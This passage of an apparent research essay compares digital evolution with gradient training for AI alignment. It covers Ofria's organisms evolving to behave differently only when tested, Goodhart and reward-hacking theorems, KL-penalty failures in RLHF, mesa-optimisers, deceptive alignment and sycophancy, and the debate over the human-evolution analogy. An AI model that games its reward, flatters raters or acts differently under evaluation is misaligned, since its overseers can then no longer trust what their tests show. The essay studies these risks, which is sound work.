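Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Charles Ofria, who co-wrote the EQU paper, on how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates. The organisms can become robust, so that mutations do less harm, but they can also gain by copying themselves faster. Ofria wanted to study robustness on its own, so he tried to remove every mutation that increased the copying rate.

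Each time a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. It was meant to remove mutants that copied themselves faster and keep the rest. Copying rates levelled off, as Ofria expected, but then started to rise again.

As in the EQU experiment, organisms could run faster by performing tasks. The inputs for these tasks varied at random in the main environment but were always the same in the test environment, which is why the test failed. The population evolved code that stopped replication when the test's inputs appeared. These organisms didn't seem to replicate at all in the test, so they passed it, and they copied themselves quickly once they were back in the main environment.

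Programs can evolve to behave differently in a test without any intent to deceive. For example, two mutants might both copy themselves faster than their parents. One does so everywhere, and the test removes it. The other happens to contain an instruction that makes it stall on the test's particular inputs, so it survives and its offspring inherit the instruction. After enough repetitions, most of the population will stall in the test, although no program in it represents the test as a test. Stalling on those inputs would have been useless before Ofria introduced the screening, so the screening created the pressure for it. Likewise, when language models behave differently during evaluations, the difference alone does not prove that they intend to deceive.

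Ofria first tried giving the test the same random distribution of inputs as the main environment. That helped, but copying rates kept rising. The organisms now used the random numbers to perform the tasks that increased their speed only some of the time. One that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of getting through the test, and could still benefit from the task afterwards. Unlike in the first failure, the organisms behaved the same way in the test as outside it, but the test covered only a sample of their behaviour.

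Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and deleting, in real time, any organism that tried to replicate faster than its ancestors had. This removed the difference between the test and main environments. It also required him to know every organism's ancestry, monitor its copying rate continuously and be able to delete it immediately. That is feasible in a simulation, but it would be hard with software running on other people's computers.

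The account is good evidence that selection can produce test-dependent behaviour in very simple programs. It can't show how readily this happens, because it omits how many populations Ofria ran and how many generations each workaround took to evolve.

### Self-copying programs from random code

Ray and Lenski's team each started with a hand-written program that copied itself. More recently, researchers have studied whether self-copying can arise without such a program. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) mentions an early case in which John Koza found self-replicating Lisp programs by random search. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues studied the question on a much larger scale.

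One experiment starts with a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. The main language has ten instructions, including two that copy a byte. Every other byte value does nothing. In each round, the computer joins programs into random pairs, runs each pair as one program, and splits it into two again. The programs can overwrite themselves and each other while they run. There is no fitness function, and the system never adds or removes a program.

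The researchers detected self-copying programs by how well the soup compressed. They calculated the average information per byte from how often each byte value occurs, then subtracted the compressed size per byte. Random bytes score close to zero because they don't compress. A soup full of copies scores much higher because a compressor needs to store the repeated program only once.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ran 1,000 soups of random programs, and self-copying programs took over in 40% of them within 16,000 rounds. This happened about as often when the researchers switched off random mutation. To check whether the soups usually contained a replicator by chance from the start, they ran another 1,000 for only 128 rounds, and just three showed a takeover. When they planted a working replicator in the soup, it took over within 128 rounds 22% of the time. This suggests that only one or two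 soups in a hundred start with a replicator as good as the planted one. The researchers conclude that most replicators arise because programs modify themselves and each other.

Whether replicators arise depends heavily on the programming language. In a variant of Forth in which a single byte can copy itself, replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the shortest replicator the researchers could write was 60 bytes long, and none arose in billions of executions. None arose in a variant they designed to allow a 25-byte replicator either. Replicators planted by the researchers often took over in both languages, so the difficulty was in producing the first one. The researchers suspect that the length of the shortest replicator matters, but they have no general theory that predicts which languages will produce one.

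The researchers also ran a grid of 16-byte programs on an emulator of the Z80, a real microprocessor. Replicators appeared there too. The early ones copied themselves through the processor's stack, and later ones that used its built-in instructions for copying blocks of memory usually replaced them.

Ray, in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, warned that programs evolving in the machine code of real computers could become viruses that were hard to eradicate, which is one reason he used a simulated computer. More reassuringly, he added that real machine languages might not support much evolution anyway because they are brittle, meaning that almost any random change breaks the program. But the Z80's machine language supported several generations of replicators, even though its designers weren't trying to make a language that could evolve.

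But the researchers did design the environment around the Z80. Their grid repeatedly joined neighbouring programs and let one overwrite the other, which ordinary operating systems try to prevent. The 46% of populations that evolved EQU and the 40% of soups that produced replicators also come from worlds that people built so that programs could copy, vary and compete. These rates can't be used to estimate how often parasites or test-dependent behaviour would arise in systems built for other purposes. It is also disputed whether deployed AI systems form an evolving population at all.

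### Core War with a language model writing the mutations

Brittleness is less of an obstacle when a language model makes the changes, since it can propose edits that leave the program working. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Digital Red Queen* with Core War, a game from 1984. In the game, small machine-code programs called warriors share a simulated memory and try to make each other crash. Ray had listed Core War programs among those that could copy themselves but were unlikely to be able to evolve. Other researchers later evolved warriors using random mutations, but mostly succeeded only in small versions of the game.

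Kumar's team had the language model GPT-4.1 mini write new warriors and modify existing ones. Unlike Tierra, this experiment has a fitness function. Warriors that are still running split the points awarded at each step, so a warrior scores more by surviving and by eliminating others. If one warrior crashes halfway through a two-warrior battle worth two points, it gets 0.5 points and the other gets 1.5.

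Warriors that the model wrote without evolution beat an average of 1.7% of 294 human-written warriors. The team then ran a separate evolutionary search against each of the 294. Together, the resulting warriors beat or tied with 96.3% of the human-written ones, but each beat or tied with only 27.9% on average. A warrior's success against the opponent used in its search poorly predicted its performance against others.

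Kumar and colleagues also ran a version in several rounds, in which each new warrior had to beat the winners of earlier rounds. They repeated it from 96 different starting warriors. Over the rounds, warriors did better against human-written opponents that the search had never used. Warriors from different runs also became more alike in which opponents they did well against, but their code stayed as varied as before. The convergence was weak, and they could detect it only by combining many runs.

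As with the EQU result, the outcome was easier to anticipate than the code that would produce it. The team also trained a simple statistical model to predict, from a warrior's source code, what share of human-written opponents it would beat or tie with. The model explained 46% of the variation in this share between warriors, which could help someone decide which programs to test first, but not replace the tests.

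## What theory says evolution and gradient training share

Mathematical proofs help show which results of digital evolution apply to gradient training, because their assumptions are explicit. A proof that assumes only a score and a search for candidates that do well on it covers both evolutionary algorithms and gradient descent, but one that assumes random mutation or a population of competing candidates may not cover gradient descent.

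### Four versions of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law needs few assumptions. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant describe a regulator who can't act on the true goal directly, and so accepts any state of the world whose proxy score is above a threshold. The model doesn't depend on how the regulator finds those states, and a footnote gives evolutionary selection as one way of applying the pressure. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways for the proxy and the goal to come apart:

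- In regressional Goodhart, the proxy is the goal plus noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for lucky noise.
- In extremal Goodhart, the proxy follows the goal in ordinary cases but not at extreme scores. A wind gauge, for example, may read too low in winds beyond its design limits.
- In causal Goodhart, someone raises the proxy by a route that bypasses the goal, as a teacher does by altering grades.
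- In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different goals exploits the choice of proxy.

Feldt's aircraft brakes are an example of extremal Goodhart, because the simulator recorded stress correctly until the force became too large to store. GenProg's deletion of the answer files is an example of causal Goodhart. Neither explanation depends on evolution, so both could apply to a gradient-trained system. Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent with goals, which Ofria's organisms did not have, although his screening failed in much the same way as it might have against an opponent.

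*Embedded Agency* (2019) treats regressional Goodhart as the easiest of these failures to counter, because someone who knows how noisy a score is can discount it accordingly. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate, because the system's behaviour changes sharply, often with little warning.

### What a noisy score costs

A small example shows how much is lost to noise. Suppose that every candidate has a true value, and that the proxy is this value plus a measurement error. The value and the error are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41.

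Suppose we pick the candidate with the highest proxy score out of 1,000. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, by the formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. The proxy score has a standard deviation of 1.41, so the winner's proxy score averages 1.41 × 3.24, or about 4.6. On average, half of that comes from value and half from error, so the winner's true value averages about 2.3.

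The winner's score overstates its true value, but the winner is still far better than a random candidate, whose value averages 0. Its true value is about 70% of what selecting on true value would have achieved. Searching through more candidates would improve the result further.

This reassuring result depends on the errors. Normal distributions produce very few large values. In a heavy-tailed distribution, large values become rarer more slowly than under any exponential curve. Take an error that is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger number $x$ with probability $1/x^2$. One candidate in 100 has an error above 10, and one in 10,000 has an error above 100. If true value keeps its normal distribution, the results are very different:

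| Candidates tried | Winner's proxy score, normal error | Winner's true value, normal error | Winner's proxy score, heavy-tailed error | Winner's true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 38 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 1,200 | 0.003 |

(The heavy-tailed proxy scores are medians, and the other figures are averages.)

When errors are normally distributed, a very high score usually comes from a fairly high value plus a fairly high error. When errors are heavy-tailed, a score of 38 almost always comes from one enormous error, and the candidate's value is close to that of one picked at random. Trying a million candidates makes this worse, because the search finds even larger errors.

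Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove more general versions of both results, assuming that value and error are independent. If the error is heavy-tailed and the value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected value of the accepted candidates falls back to the unselected average as the threshold rises. If the error has a light enough tail and the value has no upper limit, the expected value grows without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the effect of over-optimising a measure depends on the tail of the discrepancy. They call the law "weak" when over-optimising is useless and "strong" when it is harmful.

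Independent errors can make the search useless, but they can't make the selected candidates worse than random ones on average. Selection can do worse than random only if candidates with high error also tend to have low value, as happened with Feldt's brakes. Kwa and his co-authors say that the independence assumption seems to fail in practice, so their reassuring theorem may not apply to real systems even when the errors are light-tailed.

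They mainly study reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models. A reward model learns to imitate human ratings, and then scores the language model's answers. Developers usually add a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's. They hope this will keep the model in the region where the reward is accurate. Kwa and colleagues show that the penalty can fail. If the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed, there are always policies with an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small divergence. Such a policy behaves normally nearly all the time and very occasionally produces something with an extremely high score.

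They also tested two open reward models on random token strings and on text written by a chat model. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, although one of the tests on random strings was ambiguous. This is some evidence against this particular failure in those two models, but it doesn't settle whether the failure could occur with other rewards, such as scores from a program's tests or a simulated world.

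### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether a proxy could ever be completely safe to optimise. They compare policies, meaning rules for choosing actions. If $J_1(\pi)$ is the true reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average and $J_2(\pi)$ is its proxy reward, then the pair of rewards is hackable when two of the available policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, satisfy

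$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

In other words, some change of policy improves the proxy score but makes the true outcome worse. The definition doesn't depend on how an optimiser gets from one policy to the other, so it applies to evolution as well as to reinforcement learning.

One example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each room cleaned is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher score to cleaning the attic alone (worth 1) than to cleaning the other two rooms (worth 2). A proxy that rewards both the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher on it than another while being worth less to the owner.

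That proxy stops being safe if the robot can clean rooms with some probability. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and cleans each of the other rooms half the time, for a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 2. If it stops cleaning the kitchen and cleans each of the others 60% of the time, the proxy reward rises to 1.2 and the true reward falls to 1.2.

Skalse and his co-authors prove that this is the general case when there are finitely many states and actions and rewards depend only on what happens at each step. Suppose the available policies include an "open set", meaning that at least one policy's action probabilities can all shift slightly, in any combination, and the result is still an available policy. Then two reward functions that each distinguish between at least some of the policies can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically. Considering only policies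 that are nearly optimal on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't avoid the problem, because those sets also contain open sets.

The reason is geometric. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. Each reward function therefore has one direction in which it rises fastest. Unless the two directions coincide, some small step raises one reward and lowers the other. (If one reward function is constant, the other can't conflict with it, but a constant proxy is useless.)

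When the set of policies is finite, every true reward has some useful proxy that is unhackable but doesn't rank the policies identically. For this result, Skalse and colleagues required only that at least two of the policies differ in how often they take each action in each state. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this condition to require that, if each policy's frequencies are plotted as a point, the points don't all lie on one line.

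There is also an exact test for whether a true reward has a useful "simplification", which is a proxy that turns some strict preferences into ties but preserves existing ties and never reverses a preference. The test groups policies that have equal true reward and, within each group, subtracts one policy's frequencies from those of the others. A simplification exists exactly when the number of independent directions among all these differences is at least two less than the number among the policies' frequencies. Passing the test shows that some safe proxy exists, but not that the proxy a designer has written down is safe.

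A correct reward isn't enough if the simulator is wrong, as Sims found with his swimmers. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* treats this as a parallel problem, in which the simulator ranks two policies in the opposite order from the real world. It proves that these reversals are essentially unavoidable for large sets of policies. Even for finite sets, the conditions that guarantee a safe proxy reward don't guarantee a safe simulator.

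These theorems show only that reward hacking is possible, not that it is likely or serious. A hackable proxy has at least one bad pair of policies, but an optimiser may never encounter it, and the loss may be tiny. The definition even counts cases where a policy scores poorly on the proxy but would do very well in reality, and an optimiser is unlikely to find such a policy. Skalse and his co-authors call their definition "arguably too strict". Experiments are needed to show how often hacking happens, and they cite some by Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-built proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

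*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way closer to ordinary usage. The proxy must first correlate with the true reward over the behaviour of some base policy, such as typical human driving. Reward hacking then occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy with lower true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the earlier one. The newer definition also depends on the policy the optimiser produces, so one method could count as reward hacking while another trained on the same proxy does not.

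### Traits that change together

Selection can also change things that the score doesn't measure. Biologists predict these correlated responses with an equation due to Russell Lande:

$$\Delta z = G\beta.$$

Here $\Delta z$ lists the change in each trait's average over one generation, and $\beta$ lists how strongly selection acts directly on each trait. $G$ is a table of the traits' heritable variances and covariances.

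Imagine breeding programs that differ in running time and accuracy. On suitable scales, each trait has a heritable variance of 1. Their covariance is 0.6, because programs that take longer tend to check their work more thoroughly. The breeder selects against running time with strength 0.5 and ignores accuracy:

$$\begin{pmatrix} \Delta z_{\text{time}} \\ \Delta z_{\text{accuracy}} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} -0.5 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.5 \\ -0.3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

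Accuracy falls by 0.3 although nobody selected against it. To keep accuracy constant, the breeder would have to select for it with strength 0.3, and running time would then fall by only 0.32. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar response, in which a charge on the length of language models' answers also lowered their accuracy.

A small gradient step has the same form as Lande's equation, although a single network has no heritable variation. The overlap between two behaviours' gradients replaces the covariance, so shared weights can tie behaviours together as shared genes tie traits together. Suppose one behaviour equals $w_1$ and another equals $0.6w_1 + 0.8w_2$. Gradient descent lowers the first by 0.5 by reducing only $w_1$, because $w_2$ has no effect on it. The second then falls by 0.3, as accuracy did.

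This is one of the better cases for carry-over, and it also allows some prediction. Breeders can estimate $G$ by comparing relatives, and engineers can calculate the overlap between two behaviours before training on either. But both calculations are local, because $G$ changes as selection continues and gradients change as the weights move. They also work only for traits that someone has thought to measure.

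### From random perturbations to a gradient

Evolution strategies are the closest link between the two methods. The algorithm keeps one set of weights, $\theta$. In each round it draws $n$ random vectors $\epsilon_i$ from a standard normal distribution, adds $\sigma\epsilon_i$ to the weights, and records the score $R$ of each altered network. Then it updates the weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(\theta + \sigma\epsilon_i)\,\epsilon_i.$$

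The number $\sigma$ sets the size of the perturbations, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Perturbations that scored well get more weight in the sum, so $\theta$ moves towards them.

If the perturbations are small and the score is smooth, the score of an altered network is approximately

$$R(\theta + \sigma\epsilon) \approx R(\theta) + \sigma\,\epsilon \cdot \nabla R(\theta),$$

where $\nabla R$ is the gradient, the list of slopes for every weight. Multiply both sides by $\epsilon/\sigma$ and average over many random vectors. The first term disappears, because $\epsilon$ points in opposite directions equally often. The second averages to $\nabla R(\theta)$, because the components of $\epsilon$ are independent and each has variance 1. On average, then, the algorithm takes a gradient step without calculating any derivatives.

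For example, the one-weight network from the introduction had $w = 1$, an input of 2 and a right answer of 6, and the slope of its squared error was −16. Changing $w$ to 1.1 gives a squared error of 14.44, and changing it to 0.9 gives 17.64. Subtracting the second error from the first and dividing by 0.2, the difference between the two weights, also gives −16.

*A Scalable Finite Difference Method for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an implementation of evolution strategies that uses pairs of opposite perturbations. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) briefly proves that, as the number of perturbations grows, the basic update approaches a finite-difference estimate, which is based on differences between nearby scores.

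This evolutionary algorithm and gradient descent move in roughly the same direction when they use the same score and small perturbations. If small changes toward reward hacking raise the score, both methods will tend to make them. The result doesn't extend to every form of digital evolution, because the derivation doesn't cover programs that copy themselves and fails if a single mutation can change a program completely.

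### Where the search method matters

Larger perturbations break the equivalence. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2017), from a team led by Joel Lehman, stresses that evolution strategies are meant to improve the average score across many perturbed copies of a network, not to use tiny perturbations to estimate the gradient at a single setting of the weights. Suppose one setting scores 10, but four out of five perturbed copies of it score 0, so the copies average 2. Another setting scores only 8, but so do all its copies. An evolution strategy favors the second setting, while exact gradient descent could settle on the first.

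In 2001, the biologist Claus Wilke and colleagues saw something similar in Avida when they set fast-copying organisms against slower ones that were less sensitive to mutation. The fast organisms won at low mutation rates, but the slower ones won once the rate was high enough. This is called "survival of the flattest" because the slower organisms sit on a lower but flatter part of the fitness landscape.

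A hypothetical example shows why. A fast organism makes ten copies of itself while a slow one makes six, so the fast one wins as long as most of the copies work. But if mutation leaves only 30% of the fast organism's copies working and 70% of the slow one's, the fast organism has 3 working offspring and the slow one has 4.2. The junk code described earlier spread for a similar reason.

An exploit that works only at very precise settings should therefore be harder for a noisy evolutionary search to keep than for exact gradient descent. This offers little reassurance, since evolution strategies did find the Q\*bert bug. Ordinary training is noisy too, because stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that, under idealised conditions, this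 noise would also make some minima more likely than others, in proportion to their Bayesian "evidence". Other things being equal, broad minima have more evidence than narrow ones.

Populations make a larger difference. Parasites need a population whose members interact and reproduce, and not every evolutionary algorithm has one. Evolution strategies create many altered networks, but these don't interact or have descendants, and the algorithm merges their scores into one update. A population can also keep a damaged lineage alive alongside healthy ones, as happened on one route to EQU in Avida. A single network has no healthy copy to return to unless someone has saved one.

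The methods also get different amounts of information from each trial. Scoring a candidate gives an evolutionary algorithm one number. Backpropagation, the usual way of calculating gradients, gives a slope for every weight, using a few times the computation needed to run the network. If the score is linear in $d$ weights, an evolution strategy needs roughly $d$ pairs of opposite perturbations, or about a million pairs for a million weights, before the noise in its estimate shrinks to the size of the gradient. Real searches often use far fewer, partly because noise cancels over many small steps, and researchers have applied evolution strategies to large language models. Still, gradient training can usually optimise a large network much further with the same computation, which gives it more opportunity to exploit a flawed score.

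But gradient descent can follow a score only where the score has a slope. GenProg's trick of deleting the answer files had no useful halfway stage, because a program either deletes the files or doesn't, and a file system isn't differentiable. Evolution can make the whole change in one mutation and then keep it.

Reinforcement learning largely removes any protection this might give gradient-trained models from such exploits, because it needs only a score for each attempt, not the slope of the reward. If a model tries a trick once in 10,000 attempts, a run of a million attempts will include about 100 successes for training to reinforce. In this respect, reinforcement learning is closer to evolution than to training on right answers.

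Training can't reinforce the trick if the model never tries it. Evolution has a similar limit, as the 50 Avida populations rewarded only for EQU showed. The exploits a search can reach depend on what it is already likely to try. For a language model, that includes tricks it has learned from human text, whereas a population of random programs has to find every trick by chance.

### Whether the network matters more than the optimiser

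The choice of search method might not matter much if the network itself largely determines the result. Mingard and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this for networks that fit all their training examples. Many functions can fit the same examples and still disagree about new ones. The researchers estimated how often SGD arrives at each function. They compared this with the probability of getting the same function without gradients, by drawing weights at random and keeping only draws that fit the examples.

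The two sets of probabilities correlated closely. A tiny fraction of the possible functions accounted for most of the probability under both methods, and these were mainly simple functions that did well on new examples. Mingard and his co-authors conclude that the bias toward such functions comes mostly from the network rather than from SGD, because far more settings of the network's weights produce simple functions than complicated ones.

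If this holds generally, evolving a network's weights might produce much the same behaviour as training them by gradient descent. That would support the claim that gradient training behaves like evolution. But it would also mean that what a search varies matters more than whether the search is evolutionary. Most of the classic experiments would then be less informative about modern AI, since Tierra's programs and Sims's creatures are nothing like a large neural network.

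The evidence comes from small classification problems, which are very different from training a large language model. Developers stop training language models on text before they predict every word correctly, and usually then train them by reinforcement learning, where the model's own behaviour determines what it learns from next. There is also a theoretical reason for caution. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* finds that SGD would match this kind of random sampling if the noise in its gradients were constant and equally strong in every direction, which is a demanding condition.

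The correlation is also only approximate, and the researchers discuss "second order effects" where the optimiser makes a difference. Those effects could matter a great deal for safety, because two networks may agree on nearly all ordinary inputs and differ on the rare ones where a failure would be serious.

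## The argument from human evolution about what goals training produces

Two networks can behave identically throughout training while pursuing different things, and the difference may appear only when circumstances change. Many AI safety researchers expect this to happen with advanced AI, and they often point to human beings as the precedent. Their argument has four steps:

1. Natural selection favoured organisms that left more descendants.
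2. It produced humans, who want other things. People enjoy sweet food and sex, and many of them use contraception.
3. Training favours networks with low error or high reward, much as natural selection favoured reproductive success.
4. A trained system that can pursue goals may therefore pursue something other than low error or high reward.

Critics mostly dispute whether step 3 holds in the respect that matters, though some also reject step 2. One species is enough to show that such a mismatch can happen, but not that it usually does.

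### How training could produce a different goal

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave the argument a vocabulary that researchers still use. They call a system an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching.

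Training is an optimiser, and it might produce a network that is also an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimiser and such a network a mesa-optimiser. Programmers write the base objective, which is the score used in training, but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever the network's own search optimises for.

In these terms, evolution is a base optimiser and human brains are mesa-optimisers. Hubinger and his co-authors warn in a footnote that the comparison won't "live up to intense scrutiny". They offer it as an illustration and, to some extent, as proof that a base optimiser can produce mesa-optimisers, but they rest their case on other arguments.

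One of these is a simple model of when training would favour a network that searches for itself. Suppose training has $P$ bits of optimisation power to spend, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidates. Spending $f(x)$ of them produces a network that can do $x$ bits of searching on any task it meets. Training divides the rest among $N$ tasks, each of which needs a completely different strategy. The power applied to each task is then

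$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

Suppose $P$ is 1,000 and each bit of internal search uses up 10. With five tasks, a network that does no searching gets 200 bits of tuning per task, while putting everything into search would give it only 100. With 100 tasks, the first figure falls to 10 and the second stays at 100. Varied tasks therefore favour networks that search, although Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes questionable assumptions.

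The network may search for the wrong thing, because training checks only its outputs. For example, an agent might be rewarded for reaching the door in a maze, and every door in training might be red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things would then earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, the second agent would navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door.

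The wrong objective may also be easier to learn. If a child avoided stubbing its toe only to help spread its genes, it would have to work out that the injury might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later. An innate dislike of pain is much simpler. Early humans also couldn't learn about genes from their senses, so evolution would have had to build the concept into the brain through DNA.

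That last difficulty applies less well to language models, whose training text contains a lot about what people want. But a system can understand an objective without adopting it. Hubinger and colleagues worry about "deceptive alignment", in which a system satisfies the base objective only as a means to something else.

### A wrong score and a wrong goal

This framework separates two failures that need different fixes. The first is reward hacking, where the score is wrong, as with Sims's falling towers. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "outer alignment" for the task of preventing it.

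In the second kind of failure, the score is right but the system pursues something else. Preventing this is called inner alignment. The maze agent is correctly rewarded for reaching the door, so improving the score would not help. The agent needs to train in mazes with doors of other colours.

The human analogy is supposed to be evidence for the second failure, so examples of reward hacking don't support it directly.

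### Yudkowsky and Soares's stronger version

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw a much stronger conclusion in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, the chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For" uses evolution to caution against the intuitive idea that developers who keep selecting friendly AI will end up with friendly AI.

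*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, the book's online supplement to that argument, begins with squirrels. Selection favoured an instinct to hide nuts because the ancestors of squirrels had to survive the winter before they had brains that could understand winter and reproduction and plan to leave descendants. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans came to like sugar in the same way. Taste was a proxy for nutrition, which was a proxy for reproduction, and both links weakened once people could manufacture food.

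They argue that gradient descent also tends to pick up whatever mechanism most easily produces immediately useful behaviour. They expect a superintelligent AI to inherit a mess of such drives, though they think any method of growing one would run into complications, some with no parallel in biology.

Their main example from current AI is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to flatter users. But they also say that training often rewarded flattery. If so, the score was wrong and the models learned it well, which is the first failure. Their better argument for the second failure is that the training data are ambiguous, since being helpful and appearing helpful to the rater fit the same examples.

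Yudkowsky has also given a reason why training might produce the wrong goals even when it produces the right abilities. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, quotes Yudkowsky's 2022 argument that reality "hits back" at false beliefs, because they lead to wrong predictions, which training corrects. Training does not correct a wrong goal that produces the right behaviour on the training examples. Byrnes also summarises the opposite view, held by Beren Millidge and others, that it is usually easier to learn what people want than how to achieve it. For example, a person who doesn't know how to make a deadly virus can still be firmly against making one.

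### Evolution shaped a learning process

Quintin Pope rejects step 3. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), he argues that evolution shaped how humans learn, and that learning within a lifetime is a much better comparison for AI training. Genes change slightly from one generation to the next, whereas a brain learns from rewards and prediction errors throughout its life.

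Pope describes ancestral and modern humans as separate "training runs" of the same learning process on different data. On this account, a modern person who loves ice cream has a brain that trained on ice cream, not one that evolution trained only on the savannah. If so, human history provides no example of a trained system whose behaviour changed when it met new circumstances.

Pope uses the same two levels to explain why human abilities grew so suddenly, a jump that some researchers expect AI to repeat in a "sharp left turn". At two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, but before culture existed, what it learned was lost at death. Once people could pass on even one ten-thousandth of what they learned, their knowledge could grow about 100,000 times faster than evolution had been accumulating it. Pope doesn't expect the same kind of jump in AI,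 because developers don't give billions of times more training to learners whose knowledge is discarded than to the process that designs them.

Quintin Pope compares evolution to a carmaker called EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode because its managers are "insane space clowns" who use landmines as hubcaps. He argues that other carmakers can learn nothing from these explosions. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that Pope's standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases, because it excludes any case with a known mechanism that doesn't directly apply to AI. Pope replies that two situations can look alike but have completely different causes, in which case we can't learn anything about one from the other.

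Pope is right that the mechanism matters. His point is strong against predictions about speed, because training a network has no counterpart to the death of each learner, but it is weaker against the claim about goals. The maze agent pursued red objects because its training data fitted two objectives equally well, and neither death nor DNA was involved.

Pope has also argued that methods with access to a system's internals, such as gradient descent, control it better than evolution can, even if the people using them don't understand how the system works. This seems plausible for behaviour that training tests. But if two objectives produce identical outputs on every training example, they get the same score, so which one the network learns must depend on something else, such as which is simpler for it to represent.

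### Byrnes's corrected analogy

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor analogy for training, but he thinks the corrected analogy is still worrying. He compares the human genome to the code that programmers write, a lifetime's learning to training, and an adult to the trained system. The programmer is an imagined demigod called Ev, who designed humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to be as genetically successful as possible.

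Ev gives her humans a powerful learning algorithm and some sensible innate drives, including an aversion to pain and a liking for sugar. She tests the design in Africa, where it works well. When she comes back in 2025, people are eating ice cream, exploring video games indoors and taking drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them. Ev would have found most of this very hard to predict, even though she specified every drive herself.

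Correcting the analogy changes which failure it illustrates. The drives Ev gave people act as a reward function, and they no longer matched her purpose well once humans could invent new things. This is mostly the first failure, a wrong score, as with Sims's towers. The second failure can also occur, because people don't simply pursue whatever stimulates their drives; Byrnes, for example, says he doesn't want to take cocaine.

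Ev was also absent for 100,000 years, whereas AI developers can test and supervise their systems. Byrnes accepts that real-time supervision could make a big difference, but he doubts that testing before release can justify much confidence in an AI that goes on learning and inventing, because its later options won't exist at the time of the test. His story is therefore more relevant to AI that works autonomously for long periods than to a model that answers one question at a time.

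### Whether humans are a failure

Jacob Cannell disputes step 2. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he says that evolution's measure of success is something like the number of copies of a species' genes, and that humans score over 10,000 times higher than a typical great ape species. If intelligence tended to make species stop reproducing, he would expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations that died out for this reason. Few people consciously try to spread their genes, but he thinks only the score matters.

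A commenter on the post, TekhneMakre, replies that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to others, not large populations. Such genes can spread even if they harm the species. For example, suppose half of a population of 100 carry a gene that reduces everyone's offspring by a quarter but gives carriers 10% more than non-carriers. If each organism would otherwise leave one descendant, the 50 non-carriers leave 37.5 and the 50 carriers leave 41.25. The population falls to about 79, but the gene's share rises from 50% to 52%. By this measure, people who could have more children and choose not to are doing badly.

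Cannell answers that humans are not a failure by any reasonable measure, and his argument requires only that. Byrnes thinks the question has no answer because it depends on what we imagine Ev wanted. For instance, Ev might or might not mind if people replaced their DNA with something better.

Much of this disagreement comes from confusing motives with results. Humans can want things other than reproductive success and still be extremely numerous. Cannell's argument gives some reason to think that a mismatch in goals needn't ruin the outcome, but it doesn't show that the goals match.

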